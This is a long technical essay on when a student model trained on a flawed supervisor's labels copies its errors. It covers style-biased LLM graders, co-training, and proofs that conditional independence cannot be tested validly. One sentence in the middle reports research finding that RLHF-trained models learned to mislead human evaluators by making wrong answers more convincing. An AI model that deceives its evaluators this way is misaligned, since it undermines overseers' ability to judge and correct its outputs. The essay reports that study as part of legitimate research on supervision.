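# Testing whether a student model's input reveals what misleads its supervisor

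## What must be independent of what, and why the supervisor's errors then act as noise

Much of machine learning fits a model, the student, to examples labelled by a supervisor, which may be a person, a list of hand-written rules or another model. Supervisors make mistakes, and on hard tasks better labels may not be available, so researchers want to know when a student can become more accurate than its supervisor. They call this effect weak-to-strong generalisation when the student is the more capable of the two.

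Whether the supervisor's errors act as noise depends largely on whether the student can predict them. If the student's input shows where the supervisor goes wrong, the student fits the supervisor's labels best by making the same errors. Otherwise, the errors look like random noise, which averages out when the student learns from many examples. This is a question of statistical independence, which statisticians have tests for, so it may be possible to check a training set-up with data before anyone relies on the student.

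### A swayed grader and a student that sees less

Take a grader who reads short arguments and marks each one valid or invalid. The grader is mostly competent, but the prose has an influence it should not have. Fluent nonsense sometimes passes, and sound reasoning in clumsy sentences sometimes fails. A developer wants to train a student on these marks, and first strips every submission down to its bare argument, premises and conclusion in one fixed format. Four symbols describe the situation:

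- **S**, the cues: the evidence the supervisor relies on that leads it into error. Here this is the style of the prose.
- **X**, the student's input: everything about an example that the student sees in training and in use. Here this is the bare argument.
- **Y**, the truth: 1 if the argument is valid, 0 if it is not.
- **W**, the supervisor's label: the grader's mark, which sometimes differs from Y.

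Graders of this sort exist. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, had a language model rewrite 504 papers submitted to the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference in a more confident and a more hesitant style, with instructions to leave the science unchanged. The hesitant versions contained 13.6 hedging expressions per thousand words, and the confident ones 0.8. Across six language models acting as reviewers, confidence had a strong and consistent effect on the evaluation. Rewriting towards native or non-native English had a much smaller effect, which varied by model. Instructions do not remove the bias either. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, explicitly told two models not to penalise informal language, but the models still took 1.2 and 1.9 points out of ten off informal essays. Mathematics and programming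 answers lost almost nothing. The exact figures deserve little weight because there were only twenty essays per condition, but it is believable that style matters most where the right answer is hardest to check.

Cue and content are harder to separate than they appear in the example, because a hedge can be part of what a paper claims. In the conference study, the hesitant rewrites scored lowest on an automatic measure of factual consistency with the original, at 0.895, compared with 0.965 for the confident ones. Anyone who removes style from a submission has to decide what counts as style, and may also remove some of the evidence about Y.

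The condition the developer wants is that S is independent of X given Y. This means that once one knows Y, X carries no further information about S. For all values that can occur together,

P(S = s | X = x, Y = y) = P(S = s | Y = y).

The condition allows the prose and the bare argument to be related through Y, but forbids any link between them within a class. Suppose 60% of valid arguments and 30% of invalid ones arrive in polished prose. The bare argument then helps to predict the prose, because a reader who works out that it is valid should expect polish. The condition allows this link because it runs entirely through Y. But if valid arguments about contract law mostly come from people who write for a living, while valid arguments about plumbing do not, then the topic, which is still present in the bare argument, helps to predict the prose even among valid arguments. This violates the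 condition.

Some later tests hold more than Y fixed, such as a whole text. Z stands for whatever a test holds fixed, so here Z is Y.

### From independence to noise

Suppose the grader's mark depends on three things only: the truth, the cues, and some private randomness (mood, say) unrelated to X. Then the chance of a given mark, for a given input and truth, is an average over the possible cues:

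P(W = w | X = x, Y = y) = Σₛ P(W = w | S = s, Y = y) · P(S = s | X = x, Y = y).

If S is independent of X given Y, the last factor does not change with x. Nothing else on the right contains x, so the left side does not change with x either, and W is independent of X given Y. The label's errors are then class-conditional noise, meaning that the label is wrong at one fixed rate for valid arguments and one fixed rate for invalid ones, whatever the argument is about.

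The independence depends on the supposition about W. The grader also reads the argument, and may make more errors when the argument is tangled. In that case, tangledness is itself a cue and belongs in S, and the independence fails because the bare argument shows how tangled it is.

The grader's errors can act as noise even if the grader does not behave randomly. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) object to treating a weak model's errors as noise, because the weak model usually computes its label from the same input that the student gets. The label for each input is then either right or wrong, with no chance involved. But if the student cannot see the cues that mislead the grader, the grader's errors are random from the student's point of view. For example, anyone who sees the prose can predict the errors of a grader who always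 passes fluent nonsense, but they look like chance to a student who only gets an input without the prose.

Now let the error rate be 20% in both classes. An input that is valid with probability P(Y=1|x) gets the mark "valid" in 80% of the cases where it is valid and 20% of those where it is not:

P(W=1|x) = 0.8 P(Y=1|x) + 0.2 (1 − P(Y=1|x)) = 0.2 + 0.6 P(Y=1|x).

The noise compresses the range of probabilities from 0–1 to 0.2–0.8, but it keeps their order and leaves one half unchanged. A student that has learned P(W=1|x) and answers "valid" whenever that probability exceeds one half therefore gives the same answers as it would using P(Y=1|x). *Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) starts from the general version of this formula, in which the error rates may vary with x, and works out when the best guess of W is also the best guess of Y. If the error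 rate is the same for every example, it only needs to be below one half.

The student recovers the best guess at Y that X permits, which may differ from Y. If the stripped format loses so much information that even an ideal reader would judge only 70% of arguments correctly, the student will do worse than an 80% accurate grader, even if independence holds. The learning method also matters. Cannings and colleagues simulated data in which nine in ten examples belong to one class, and flipped 30% of the labels at random. Two flexible methods, nearest neighbours and support vector machines, stayed close to the best possible error rate of 7%, especially with many examples. Linear discriminant analysis, an older method that assumes bell-shaped classes, stayed above that rate however many examples it had.

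### What changes when the input shows the cue

The same grader can badly mislead a student. Suppose a quarter of the submissions in each class have misleading prose, fluent for an invalid argument or clumsy for a valid one, regardless of what the argument is about. The grader errs on 80% of those submissions and on none of the others. Its overall error rate is therefore 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, which makes it 80% accurate.

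Suppose one student sees the full submission and another sees only the argument, the argument alone determines Y, and each student learns to predict W as well as its input permits. The first student can recognise the misleading submissions. The grader marks four out of five of these wrongly, so the best prediction of the mark is the wrong answer. The student gives that answer on every misleading submission and scores 75% overall. For the second student, the errors are the 20% noise of the previous calculation, so the best prediction of the mark is always the correct answer, and it scores 100%.

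| | Agreement with W | Accuracy on Y |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | – | 80% |
| Student that sees the prose | 95% | 75% |
| Student that sees the bare argument | 80% | 100% |

Choosing the student that best fits held-out marks would select the wrong one. The student with the prose is also less accurate than its own supervisor, because it always makes an error that the supervisor makes only frequently. Both students learn to give the majority mark among inputs that look alike. This removes errors when most of those marks are correct and reinforces them when most are wrong.

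A visible cue therefore causes this kind of harm only where it pushes the error rate above one half. If the grader had erred on 40% of the misleading submissions, the student with the prose would also have scored 100%. Supervisors' error rates can exceed one half. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (*RLHF*) trains a model to produce answers that human raters approve of. According to *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), it raised human evaluators' error rate on a question-answering task from 42.9% to 58.5% by making wrong answers more convincing.

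The grader is 80% accurate for both students, so accuracy alone cannot predict what a student will inherit. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a more precise result for students that learn by linear methods under squared error. Such a student learns the part of the supervisors' error that it can represent and filters out the rest. They construct two worlds in which the supervisors' average squared error is 5, but the student's is 3 in one world and 6 in the other. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) experimentally compares errors that a student can imitate perfectly with purely random errors.

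### Co-training, and how much independence it really needs

This argument is older than language models. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) wanted to classify web pages with very few labels. Each page has two views, the words on the page and the words in the links that lead to it. A rough rule that uses one view can label pages for a learner that uses only the other. In the notation used here, the rule's view is S, the label it assigns is W, and the learner's view is X.

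Their theorem assumes that either view alone is enough to determine the right label, that the two views are independent given that label, and that the learner can learn despite random label noise. Under these assumptions, a learner that starts with a rule only slightly better than chance can reach any accuracy short of 100% using only unlabelled pages. The starting rule must flag at least some fraction ε of all pages, and the share of positives among flagged pages must exceed the share among all pages by at least ε.

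The proof treats the rule's errors as noise. Independence gives the rule one fixed error rate per class, and Blum and Mitchell show that the two rates sum to at most 1 − 4ε². The learner can succeed in principle whenever the sum is below 1. Suppose half of all pages are positive, and the rule flags a tenth of all pages, with 60% of its flags correct. It then misses 88% of the positive pages and wrongly flags 8% of the negative ones. The sum is 0.96, which is low enough, but the learner needs a great many pages because the signal is so weak.

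Unequal error rates call for one more step, since one half is no longer the right threshold. If a grader passes a share *a* of invalid arguments and fails a share *b* of valid ones, then

P(W=1|x) = a + (1 − a − b) P(Y=1|x),

a relation that *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) derives in a recent form. With *a* at 60% and *b* at 10%, most marks are "valid" whatever the argument, and a naive student would call everything valid. Blum and Mitchell's remedy is to flip some labels on purpose. Turning a random third of the "valid" marks into "invalid" brings both error rates to 40%, and the usual threshold works again. When nobody knows the rates, one can try many amounts of flipping and compare the results on separate test data. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) cites their paper for the class-conditional noise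 model itself.

On 1,051 university web pages, co-training from twelve labelled pages cut the combined classifier's error from 11.1% to 5.0%. Blum and Mitchell call the independence assumption somewhat plausible, since different people write a page and the links to it. But they also say their own theorem counts against it, because an assumption must be very strong if it lets unlabelled data and a slight hint determine the right answer.

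Later theorists weakened the independence assumption, first to limited dependence and then to a property known as expansion. Wang and Zhou (2017) recount these steps in *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* and add a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. In an example from Balcan, Blum and Yang's *Co-Training and Expansion*, each view is a list of numbers, and the second view copies the first except for one entry redrawn at random. The views are highly dependent, yet repeated rounds of co-training succeed, provided the learners are never confident and wrong.

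Lang and colleagues brought this line of work to weak-to-strong training. In an appendix they recover the co-training result. Let the supervisor err at rate α, below one half, within a class, and let the student disagree with the supervisor's labels at rate d. Under independence the student's true error rate in that class is at most

(d − α) / (1 − 2α).

With two classes, the student and the label disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. If the labels are wrong at rate α, independently of the student's errors, a student with true error rate e disagrees with them at rate α + (1 − 2α)e. At α = 20%, a student that is wrong on 5% of the examples disagrees with 23% of the labels, and a perfect student still disagrees with 20% of them.

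Lang and colleagues then drop the independence assumption. Their argument instead requires a definition of neighbouring examples, such as paraphrases of a text, and a student that mostly gives neighbours the same answer. If correctly and incorrectly labelled examples are often neighbours, the student cannot copy the supervisor's mistakes without contradicting many correct labels. Expansion makes "often" precise. It holds from one group of examples to another, with constants c and q, if every relevant subset that makes up a share s > q of the first group has neighbours that make up a share greater than cs of the second. Independent views are the special case c = 1 and q = 0, where two examples are neighbours if the student's view of them is the same.

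They also measured expansion on film reviews. Their supervisor was a crude rule that labelled each review by whether "incredible" or "horrible" occurred more often, and their student was a linear classifier on embeddings, the vectors of numbers that a trained model computes from text. Among truly negative reviews, measured expansion was high, at 0.85, and the student erred on 4% while the rule erred on 11%. Among truly positive reviews, it was 0.50, and the student did no better than the rule, with error rates of 35% and 33% respectively. One data set proves little about others, but here the student corrected many of the rule's errors on negative reviews even though the rule's cue words were in its input.

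### Independent cues or independent labels

The noise derivation used the independence of S only to show that W is independent of X, and W can be independent of X even when S is not. Suppose bullet points impress half of the graders and annoy the other half. The first group errs on 40% of submissions with bullet points, the second errs on 40% of those without, and neither errs otherwise. Graders receive submissions at random, and the stripped format preserves bullet points. The student's input then reveals a cue that misleads the graders, but the error rate is 20% with or without bullet points, so the errors still act as noise to the student.

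A developer with true labels for a sample could therefore test W directly and ignore the cues. This requires less and is more relevant to what the student will learn, but the result would hold only for that pool of graders. If the annoyed graders leave, bullet points start to predict errors and the result no longer holds. Independence of the cues is more useful to establish, if possible, because it protects against every supervisor whose label depends only on the truth, those cues and unrelated randomness.

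The student does not strictly need W to be independent of X given Y. Suppose a grader errs on 10% of short arguments and 40% of long ones, in both classes. Length is visible in X, so W depends on X given Y, and a good test with enough data will detect this. But by the theorem of Cannings and colleagues, the best guess of the grader's mark is still the best guess of the true label, because both error rates are below one half. Evidence of dependence is a warning that the student could copy the grader's mistakes, but whether it will depends on how strong the dependence is and which inputs it affects.

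### What a statistical test promises

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that data might refute. Here the null hypothesis is that X and S are independent given Z, which is the desirable case. The test takes n examples with recorded values of X, S and Z, and either rejects the null hypothesis or does not. A false alarm, or Type I error, is rejecting independence when it holds. A miss, or Type II error, is failing to reject it when X does reveal something about S. The level of a test is the rate of false alarms its user permits, often 5%, and its power is the rate at which it detects a given real dependence. A test that ignores the data and rejects at random 5% of the time has both a level and a power of 5%, so power is useful only to the extent that it exceeds the level.

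The null contains infinitely many distributions, so a guarantee about false alarms has to specify how it applies across them. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2019) distinguishes three guarantees. A test is valid at sample size n if its false-alarm rate is at most the chosen level for every distribution in the null. It has uniform asymptotic validity if the highest false-alarm rate across the null settles at or below the level as n grows, so that one large enough sample size keeps any excess over the level as small as desired for every distribution. It has pointwise asymptotic validity if the rate settles at or below the level for each distribution separately, though some distributions may need far larger samples than others.

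The last guarantee is much weaker than it sounds. Imagine null distributions numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a test that gives false alarms half the time on distribution k until the sample exceeds 1,000k examples, and 5% of the time after that. The test is pointwise valid at the 5% level, yet with a million examples it still gives false alarms half the time on every distribution from number 1,000 upwards. A developer has one data set of fixed size and does not know which distribution produced it, so pointwise validity gives no assurance about the developer's own result. Shah and Peters therefore treat uniform validity as the minimum one should want in practice. They also prove that when Z is continuous, a test whose false alarm rate stays at or below a chosen level for every null distribution cannot detect any form of dependence with probability above that level.

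## The proof that no valid test of conditional independence has power

### What the theorem rules out

The theorem covers every distribution of continuous variables X, S and Z that has a density and keeps all three variables between −M and M, for a fixed bound M that may be infinite. In some of these distributions X and S are independent given Z (the nulls), and in the rest they are dependent given Z (the alternatives). Shah and Peters prove that, for any sample size n and any level α between 0 and 1, a test that rejects with probability at most α under every null also rejects with probability at most α under every alternative.

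A valid test is therefore no better than rejecting at random. Collecting more data does not help, because the theorem holds at every n. Bounding the variables by a finite M does not help either, even though averages then approach a normal distribution at a common rate across all the distributions, a regularity that many tests rely on. As a corollary, tests with uniform asymptotic validity have power of at most α in the limit against any given alternative.

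The proof requires Z to be continuous, but not X or S. *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing* (Neykov, Balakrishnan and Wasserman, 2020) states the result for X and S that take finitely many values. The theorem therefore applies to a yes-or-no cue when the test holds a text embedding fixed, but not when it holds only a binary Y fixed, because valid tests with power exist for discrete Z.

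The result is surprising because ordinary independence does have valid tests with power. Suppose a developer tests whether X and S are independent with nothing held fixed. If they are, every way of pairing the n inputs with the n cues is equally likely, so the real pairing should not stand out. The developer computes some measure of association for the real pairing and for 999 random shufflings of the cues, and rejects independence if the real value is among the 50 highest of the 1,000. This permutation test has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% for every null distribution and sample size. With a suitable measure, its power approaches 100% against any given form of dependence as n grows.

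The same method would work for conditional independence if the developer could shuffle the cues among examples that share the same value of Z. But when Z is continuous, no two examples share a value. The developer can shuffle among examples with similar values instead, but this is valid only if the distributions of X and S change little between similar values of Z, and the null hypothesis includes cases where they change a lot.

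### The thirtieth decimal place

He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025) give an example of such a distribution in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*. Z is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and D is its thirtieth decimal digit. X is D plus standard normal noise, and S is D plus separate standard normal noise. The digit varies much more than the noise, so X and S have a correlation of about 0.89. Yet they are independent given Z, because Z determines D and the two noise terms are independent. To an analyst who does not look at the thirtieth digit, Z seems irrelevant, and X and S seem dependent whatever the value of Z.

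Now suppose D comes from a ten-sided die instead of from Z. X and S are then dependent given Z, but the data look the same as before except in the thirtieth digit of Z. A test that detects this dependence will give a false alarm in the original case unless it examines that digit. Someone could write a test that examines it, but the same problem then arises with the thirty-first digit.

This example involves only one kind of dependence and tests that overlook one particular digit, but Shah and Peters's proof covers every kind of dependence and every test.

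### Hiding X in the digits of Z

Suppose, contrary to the theorem, that some test has level α but rejects with a higher probability β under some alternative Q. The proof constructs a null distribution P under which the test also rejects with probability above α, so the test cannot have level α.

We produce an example from P by drawing one from Q and altering it slightly. Shah and Peters use binary digits, but decimals are easier to read. Suppose the draw from Q is x = 0.5832, s = 0.2041 and z = 0.3719.

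1. Cut all three numbers off after three decimals. This gives 0.583, 0.204 and 0.371.
2. Write the digits of x after those of z, so that z becomes 0.371583.
3. Add random digits at the end of each number. The results might be x = 0.5837, s = 0.2046 and z = 0.3715834.

The fourth to sixth decimals of the new z are 583, which gives the new x to three decimals. The rest of x is fresh noise unrelated to s. So under P, X and S are exactly independent given Z, however strongly they depended on each other under Q. The third step is included because the theorem is about distributions with a density. The noise in z begins after the copied digits, so they can still be read.

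None of the three numbers has moved by as much as 0.001. Keeping more digits in the first step makes the changes as small as one likes, for all n examples at once. (Shah and Peters treat extreme values separately, but these are rare enough to make almost no difference.)

The test's rejection region is the set of data sets on which it rejects. Suppose this region is a finite collection of boxes. Then nearly all the data sets that Q produces inside it are far enough from the edge to stay inside when every number moves by a tiny amount. The test therefore rejects under P almost as often as under Q. With enough digits, the rejection rate under P exceeds α.

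In the proof, we fix the test, the sample size and the alternative before choosing how many digits to keep. For every test that has power against some alternative, the theorem provides a null distribution on which that test gives too many false alarms, but this distribution can differ from test to test.

### Rejection regions of any shape

A rejection region can be much more complicated than a collection of boxes. For example, a test could be designed not to reject whenever the fourth to sixth decimals of Z repeat the first three of X. The construction above would not work against this test.

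Boxes can approximate any bounded region with a mismatch of arbitrarily small volume. But a small volume is not enough, because P concentrates its probability on a thin set of points, those where the digits of Z match X, and this set could lie entirely within the mismatch. For example, the data sets that the digit-checking test exempts are a minute part of all possible data sets, but P produces no others.

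Shah and Peters solve this problem by using a huge number of codes for writing X into Z. The digits of X can take K values, numbered 0 to K − 1. For each example, they draw a random shift E from the same range and add it to the number for X, starting again from 0 after K − 1. They then write the shifted number into the later digits of Z, along with π(E), which disguises the shift using a fixed permutation π of the K numbers. Anyone who knows π can recover E, and from it X. There are K! permutations, and each one gives a null distribution whose samples lie very close to those of Q.

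These null distributions have little overlap. If the shifts of a sample's n examples all differ, which is nearly certain when K is large, any small region of such samples is compatible with at most (K − n)! of the K! permutations. Averaged over all permutations, the part of the mismatch in a null distribution's support therefore has at most (K − n)!/K! times the mismatch's volume. The density of a sample can be as high as (CK)ⁿ, where C does not depend on K. But Kⁿ(K − n)!/K! approaches 1 as K grows, so the smaller volume offsets the growth in density. At least one permutation therefore gives the mismatch a probability of no more than about 2Cⁿ times its volume.

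This bound does not contain K, so one can first choose boxes that make it negligible and then choose the number of digits. Shah and Peters divide the surplus β − α into seven equal parts and show that the approximation errors total less than the surplus. The test therefore rejects under P with probability above α, which completes the proof. Although a test can avoid rejecting the samples that one code produces, it loses its power against Q if it does so for nearly all K! codes.

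### Far from every null, but close to a mixture of them

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Shah and Peters show that, by this measure, some alternatives are at least a fixed distance from every null distribution. If null distributions lay arbitrarily close to every alternative, the theorem would be unsurprising, because no test can separate two distributions that give nearly the same probability to every event.

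Their example is an alternative Q in which X and S both lie between −1 and 1 and always have the same sign. Apart from this they are uniform and unrelated, and Z is uniform and independent of both. Every null distribution on the same range is at a total variation distance of at least 1/24 from Q. To see why, let P be a null distribution at distance δ, and let f(Z) and g(Z) be the averages of X and S given Z under P. The product

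(X − f(Z)) · (S − g(Z))

has average 0 under P, because X and S are independent given Z. Under Q its average is at least 1/2 − 4δ, a bound that uses the fact that XS has average 1/4 under Q. The product always lies between −4 and 4, so its averages under P and Q can differ by at most 8δ. Hence 1/2 − 4δ ≤ 8δ, which means that δ is at least 1/24.

So for every null distribution, some event helps to distinguish it from Q. But the event differs from one null to another, and a test must use the same rejection region for all of them. The power a test can have against Q therefore depends on how close Q is to mixtures of nulls. To sample from a mixture, we pick a null distribution at random and draw the whole data set from it. A test with level α rejects such data with probability at most α, because this probability is an average of false-alarm rates that are all at most α. If mixtures come arbitrarily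 close to Q in total variation, the test also rejects with probability at most α under Q.

A short argument shows that they do for this Q. Suppose we cut the range of Z into N equal stripes and toss a coin for each. Heads makes X and S both positive whenever Z falls in that stripe, and tails makes both negative. Apart from this shared sign, X and S are uniform and unrelated. Every result of the N tosses defines a null distribution, because Z determines the stripe and the stripe determines the sign. If we toss the coins and then draw n examples, the data look exactly like data from Q as long as no two examples fall in the same stripe, because each example then has its own coin.

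The probability that any two examples share a stripe is at most n(n − 1)/2N. With 1,000 examples and a billion stripes, this is 0.05%. A valid test at the 5% level therefore rejects under Q at most 5.05% of the time, and adding stripes brings this limit arbitrarily close to 5%. The argument applies to rejection regions of any shape, so it does not require boxes. Each individual null stays far from Q, but n examples drawn from a randomly chosen null are nearly indistinguishable from n examples drawn from Q.

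Neykov and colleagues use similar stripes to give a simpler proof of the whole theorem. They divide the ranges of X, S and Z into m intervals each, and then divide each Z interval into m² smaller ones, one for every combination of an X interval and an S interval. They move each example's Z into the smaller interval that matches its X and S intervals, so Z now encodes both. They then redraw X and S uniformly within their intervals, which makes them independent given Z. Every value stays in its original interval, so none moves by more than the interval's width, 2M/m.

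Null distributions therefore come arbitrarily close to every alternative in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Total variation ignores how far probability moves, so a shift of a millionth can change it as much as a shift of a thousand. Neykov and colleagues note that closeness in Wasserstein distance suggests the theorem but does not imply it, so they complete the proof with a further argument. Their construction also shows that the problem comes from nulls in which the distribution of X and S changes abruptly between neighbouring values of Z.

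### Does pointwise validity help?

Most tests in practical use have only pointwise validity, which lets the required sample size differ from one null distribution to another. The t-test, which checks whether an average is zero, gave some reason to hope that a pointwise valid test of conditional independence could have power. In 1956 Bahadur and Savage proved that no test of a zero average can have both uniform validity and power if one assumes only a finite variance. Under that same assumption, however, the t-test is pointwise valid and consistent, which means that its power approaches 100% against every fixed alternative.

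Two earlier papers seemed to show that the same is possible for conditional independence. In 2012 Györfi and Walk published a test that was supposed to make only finitely many errors as the data accumulate, whatever the distribution. Neykov and colleagues found a gap in the proof. Györfi and Walk had assumed that if X and S are independent given the exact value of Z, they are also independent given the interval in which Z falls. The stripes above are a counterexample, because X and S are dependent given an interval that covers both positive and negative stripes. In 2011 Zhang and colleagues introduced a widely used kernel test. Their sketch of a consistency proof assumed that the estimated conditional averages share a property of the true ones. One of the researchers has since acknowledged the gap.

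Boeken, Skapinakis and colleagues (2026) gave a partial answer in *Topological Criteria for Hypothesis Testing with Finite-Precision Measurements*. They consider tests that need only finitely many digits of each number to reach a verdict, and that may also suspend judgement. This excludes a test that rejects if a measurement equals π exactly, because no finite number of digits can confirm that. They prove that a consistent test of this kind exists if and only if the null and the alternative are both countable unions of closed sets. Here, a set of distributions is closed if it contains every distribution in the problem that its members approach. Two distributions are near each other if a small movement of the data turns one into the other.

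A coin illustrates the criterion. One can test whether its probability of heads is at most one half while controlling the false-alarm rate uniformly. But no consistent finite-precision test can tell whether that probability is a rational number, because the irrational numbers are not a countable union of closed sets. Boeken and colleagues show that testing conditional independence is like the rational-number problem when Z has no isolated values. Every distribution has both conditionally independent and conditionally dependent distributions arbitrarily close to it, so the two sets cannot both be countable unions of closed sets. The result holds without any requirement on the false-alarm rate at a particular sample size. But it allows distributions without a density, and they left open whether requiring a density would make a consistent test possible.

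Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, proved that it would not, even for tests with unlimited precision. For any sequence of tests, one for each sample size, with pointwise asymptotic level α below 1, and any ε > 0, there is an alternative with a density against which the tests' limiting upper power is at most α + ε. Limiting upper power is the highest level that the power keeps returning to or approaching as the sample size grows. A consistent test would need a limiting upper power of 100% against every alternative.

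Smoothness alone does not change this. The theorem still holds if all the densities share an upper bound and the alternatives have infinitely smooth densities. It holds even if the tests have to control false alarms only on nulls that have a continuous density and in which the distribution of X and S changes continuously with Z, because these nulls share no limit on how fast the changes can be.

### Gluing null distributions together

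Shah and Peters's theorem provides a different null distribution at each sample size n on which the test gives false alarms, so the sequence of tests can still be pointwise valid. To rule out consistency, Sutherland needs a single null distribution on which the same sequence of tests keeps giving false alarms as n grows.

The building block is again a set of stripes, now alternating regularly. X and S are both in the lower half of their range when Z is in an even stripe, and both in the upper half when Z is in an odd one. As the stripes become finer, the rejection rate of any fixed test at any fixed sample size approaches its rate for the dependent distribution in which X and S are in the same randomly chosen half regardless of Z. The two distributions remain 1/2 apart in total variation however fine the stripes are, but the event that separates them becomes finer with the stripes, while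 a fixed test's rejection region stays the same.

Let ρ be the greatest lower bound on the tests' limiting upper power across all alternatives. Sutherland divides part of the range of Z into infinitely many slabs and deals with them one at a time:

1. Put the dependent distribution into one slab, with a small share of the total probability, and make X and S independent everywhere else. The whole is an alternative, so at some sample size n₁ the test rejects with probability close to ρ or higher.
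2. Replace the dependent piece with stripes so fine that the rejection rate at n₁ hardly changes. The whole is now a null distribution.
3. Go on to the next slab and repeat the procedure with a larger sample size n₂, but give all later slabs so little probability that a sample of size n₁ is unlikely to contain anything from them.

For example, if n₁ is 10,000 and the later slabs together hold a millionth of the probability, a sample of size n₁ has at most a 1% chance of containing an example from them. The later slabs therefore barely affect the false alarm rate already established at n₁.

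In the finished distribution, X and S are independent given Z within every slab, and Z also determines the slab, so the distribution is null. Yet at the sample sizes n₁, n₂, n₃, …, the false-alarm rate gets ever closer to ρ or exceeds it. If the tests have pointwise level α, ρ therefore cannot be greater than α. If they were consistent, ρ would be 100%, and the false-alarm rate for some null distribution would keep returning to nearly 100% as the sample size grows.

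### A pointwise valid test with some power everywhere

A test can have power if it only has to be pointwise valid, rather than uniformly valid. Sutherland also constructs a pointwise valid test whose limiting power is above α for every alternative, with no assumptions about smoothness or densities.

The test needs a measure of conditional dependence, Δ, that lies between 0 and 1 and is 0 only if X and S are independent given Z. Sutherland takes a countable list of pairs of events, one about X and one about S. For each pair, Sutherland takes the absolute difference between the probability of both events given Z and the product of their separate probabilities given Z, and averages it over Z. Δ is a weighted sum of these averages. To estimate Δ, one divides Z into cells, calculates the conditional probabilities within each cell from half of the data, and averages the absolute differences over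 the other half. If the cells shrink slowly enough as n grows, the estimate approaches the true Δ for every distribution, though no single rate holds for all of them.

The test then rejects at random with probability

α + (1 − α) · min(1, estimated Δ / δ),

where δ is a threshold that the user chooses. Under any null distribution the estimate tends to 0 and the rejection rate tends to α. Under an alternative, the rate tends to something higher, and it reaches 100% if Δ is at least δ. With α at 5% and δ at 0.1, an alternative with Δ = 0.02 ends up with a power of 24%, while one with Δ = 0.0001 ends up with 5.1%. Alternatives of the latter kind are why this test does not contradict the impossibility theorem: power exceeds α everywhere, but by no fixed margin.

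Lowering δ towards zero as the sample grows would make the test consistent, meaning that its power would approach 100% against every alternative. But by the gluing argument, there would also be a null distribution on which the false-alarm rate keeps returning to nearly 100%.

The guarantee about false alarms is still only pointwise, so it gives a developer with one data set little assurance.

### Are the hidden digits contrived?

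A natural objection is that no real process stores information about a writer's style in the thirtieth decimal place of a number. A standard double-precision number has only about sixteen significant digits, so in most data the thirtieth decimal place does not exist. The troublesome null distribution also depends on the test and the sample size, and a real data source does not adapt to the test that someone plans to run. He et al. accept the theorem but doubt that it explains why popular tests so often fail on ordinary data, and they trace those failures to other causes.

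As the objection says, the theorem does not predict how often a test will fail in practice. But the problem remains when Z has finitely many digits. Suppose Z can take only 2⁵³ equally likely values (about nine million billion), roughly the resolution of a double-precision number between 0 and 1. Z is then discrete, so the theorem does not strictly apply, but one can still toss a coin for each value of Z, as with the stripes. Even with a million examples, the probability that any two share a value is below 0.006%. A test that is valid for all such nulls therefore has at most 5.006% power against the alternative in which X and S always share a sign.

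The information doesn't have to be in remote digits if Z has many coordinates, as embeddings do. Splitting each of thirty independent coordinates at its median sorts the examples into 2³⁰ cells, or about a billion. For a test with 1,000 examples, one coin toss per cell is then as difficult as a billion stripes. A relationship that follows a billion coin tosses is still artificial, but a relationship that isn't random can also be too complicated for a test to learn from the available data.

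The grader from the previous section is a more natural example. Suppose that Z is the full text of a bare argument, X is a careful reader's notes on it, and S is the polish of the original prose. Notes on invalid arguments mention more mistakes, and valid arguments are more often written in polished prose. Suppose also that validity is the only connection between the notes and the polish. The text determines whether the argument is valid, so X and S are independent given Z. But a test may be unable to extract validity from the text, just as it could not extract the thirtieth digit. It will then find that notes that mention fewer mistakes go with more polished prose, and wrongly conclude that the notes reveal the polish.

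He and colleagues show that the difficulty lies entirely in this kind of extraction. If the user knows how X and S are each distributed given Z, a simple kernel test keeps its false-alarm rate within the chosen limit at every sample size and detects any fixed dependence given enough data. Otherwise, the user has to estimate these distributions from data, and can guarantee a false-alarm rate only by assuming something about how complicated they can be. The hidden digits are an extreme example of what happens without such an assumption. Calling them contrived amounts to making an assumption of this kind, which has to be precise before anyone can derive a false-alarm rate from it.

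## Assumptions under which a valid test exists

The easiest assumption to state precisely is that the conditioning variable Z takes only a few values. This holds for the grader, where Z is Y, so the impossibility theorem does not apply. Shah and Peters point out that one can then test ordinary independence separately for each value of Z and combine the results.

### Shuffling the cues within each class

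Suppose the developer has 1,000 submitted arguments with trusted labels, 500 valid and 500 invalid, and knows which ones had polished prose. Half of each class is about contract law and half about plumbing. The developer then needs to change the permutation test from the previous section in only one way, by shuffling the polish records separately within the valid and invalid arguments. To measure the association between topic and polish, the developer can calculate the share of law arguments and the share of plumbing arguments that were polished in each class, take the absolute difference between the two shares, and add the results for the two classes.

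The false-alarm rate is again at most 5% at any sample size. Shuffling across classes would not work, because valid arguments are more often polished and the shuffle would break this link. The condition allows the link, so the real data could differ from the shuffled data even if the condition held.

The developer can instead test each class at the 2.5% level and reject if either test rejects. Suppose 70% of valid law arguments are polished but only 50% of valid plumbing arguments are. With 250 of each, the test for the valid class detects this difference about 99% of the time. Separate tests suit dependence concentrated in one class, while a sum better detects weak dependence spread over many groups.

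Sutherland proves that separate tests work for any discrete Z, even one with infinitely many values. The first value to appear in the data is tested at level α/2, the next new value at α/4, and so on, so the levels never add up to more than α. If X and S are dependent given Z, they are dependent at some value of Z that has positive probability. Examples with that value keep accumulating, so the test eventually detects the dependence. This may take a long time, because at α = 5% the twentieth value is tested at a level of about one in 20 million.

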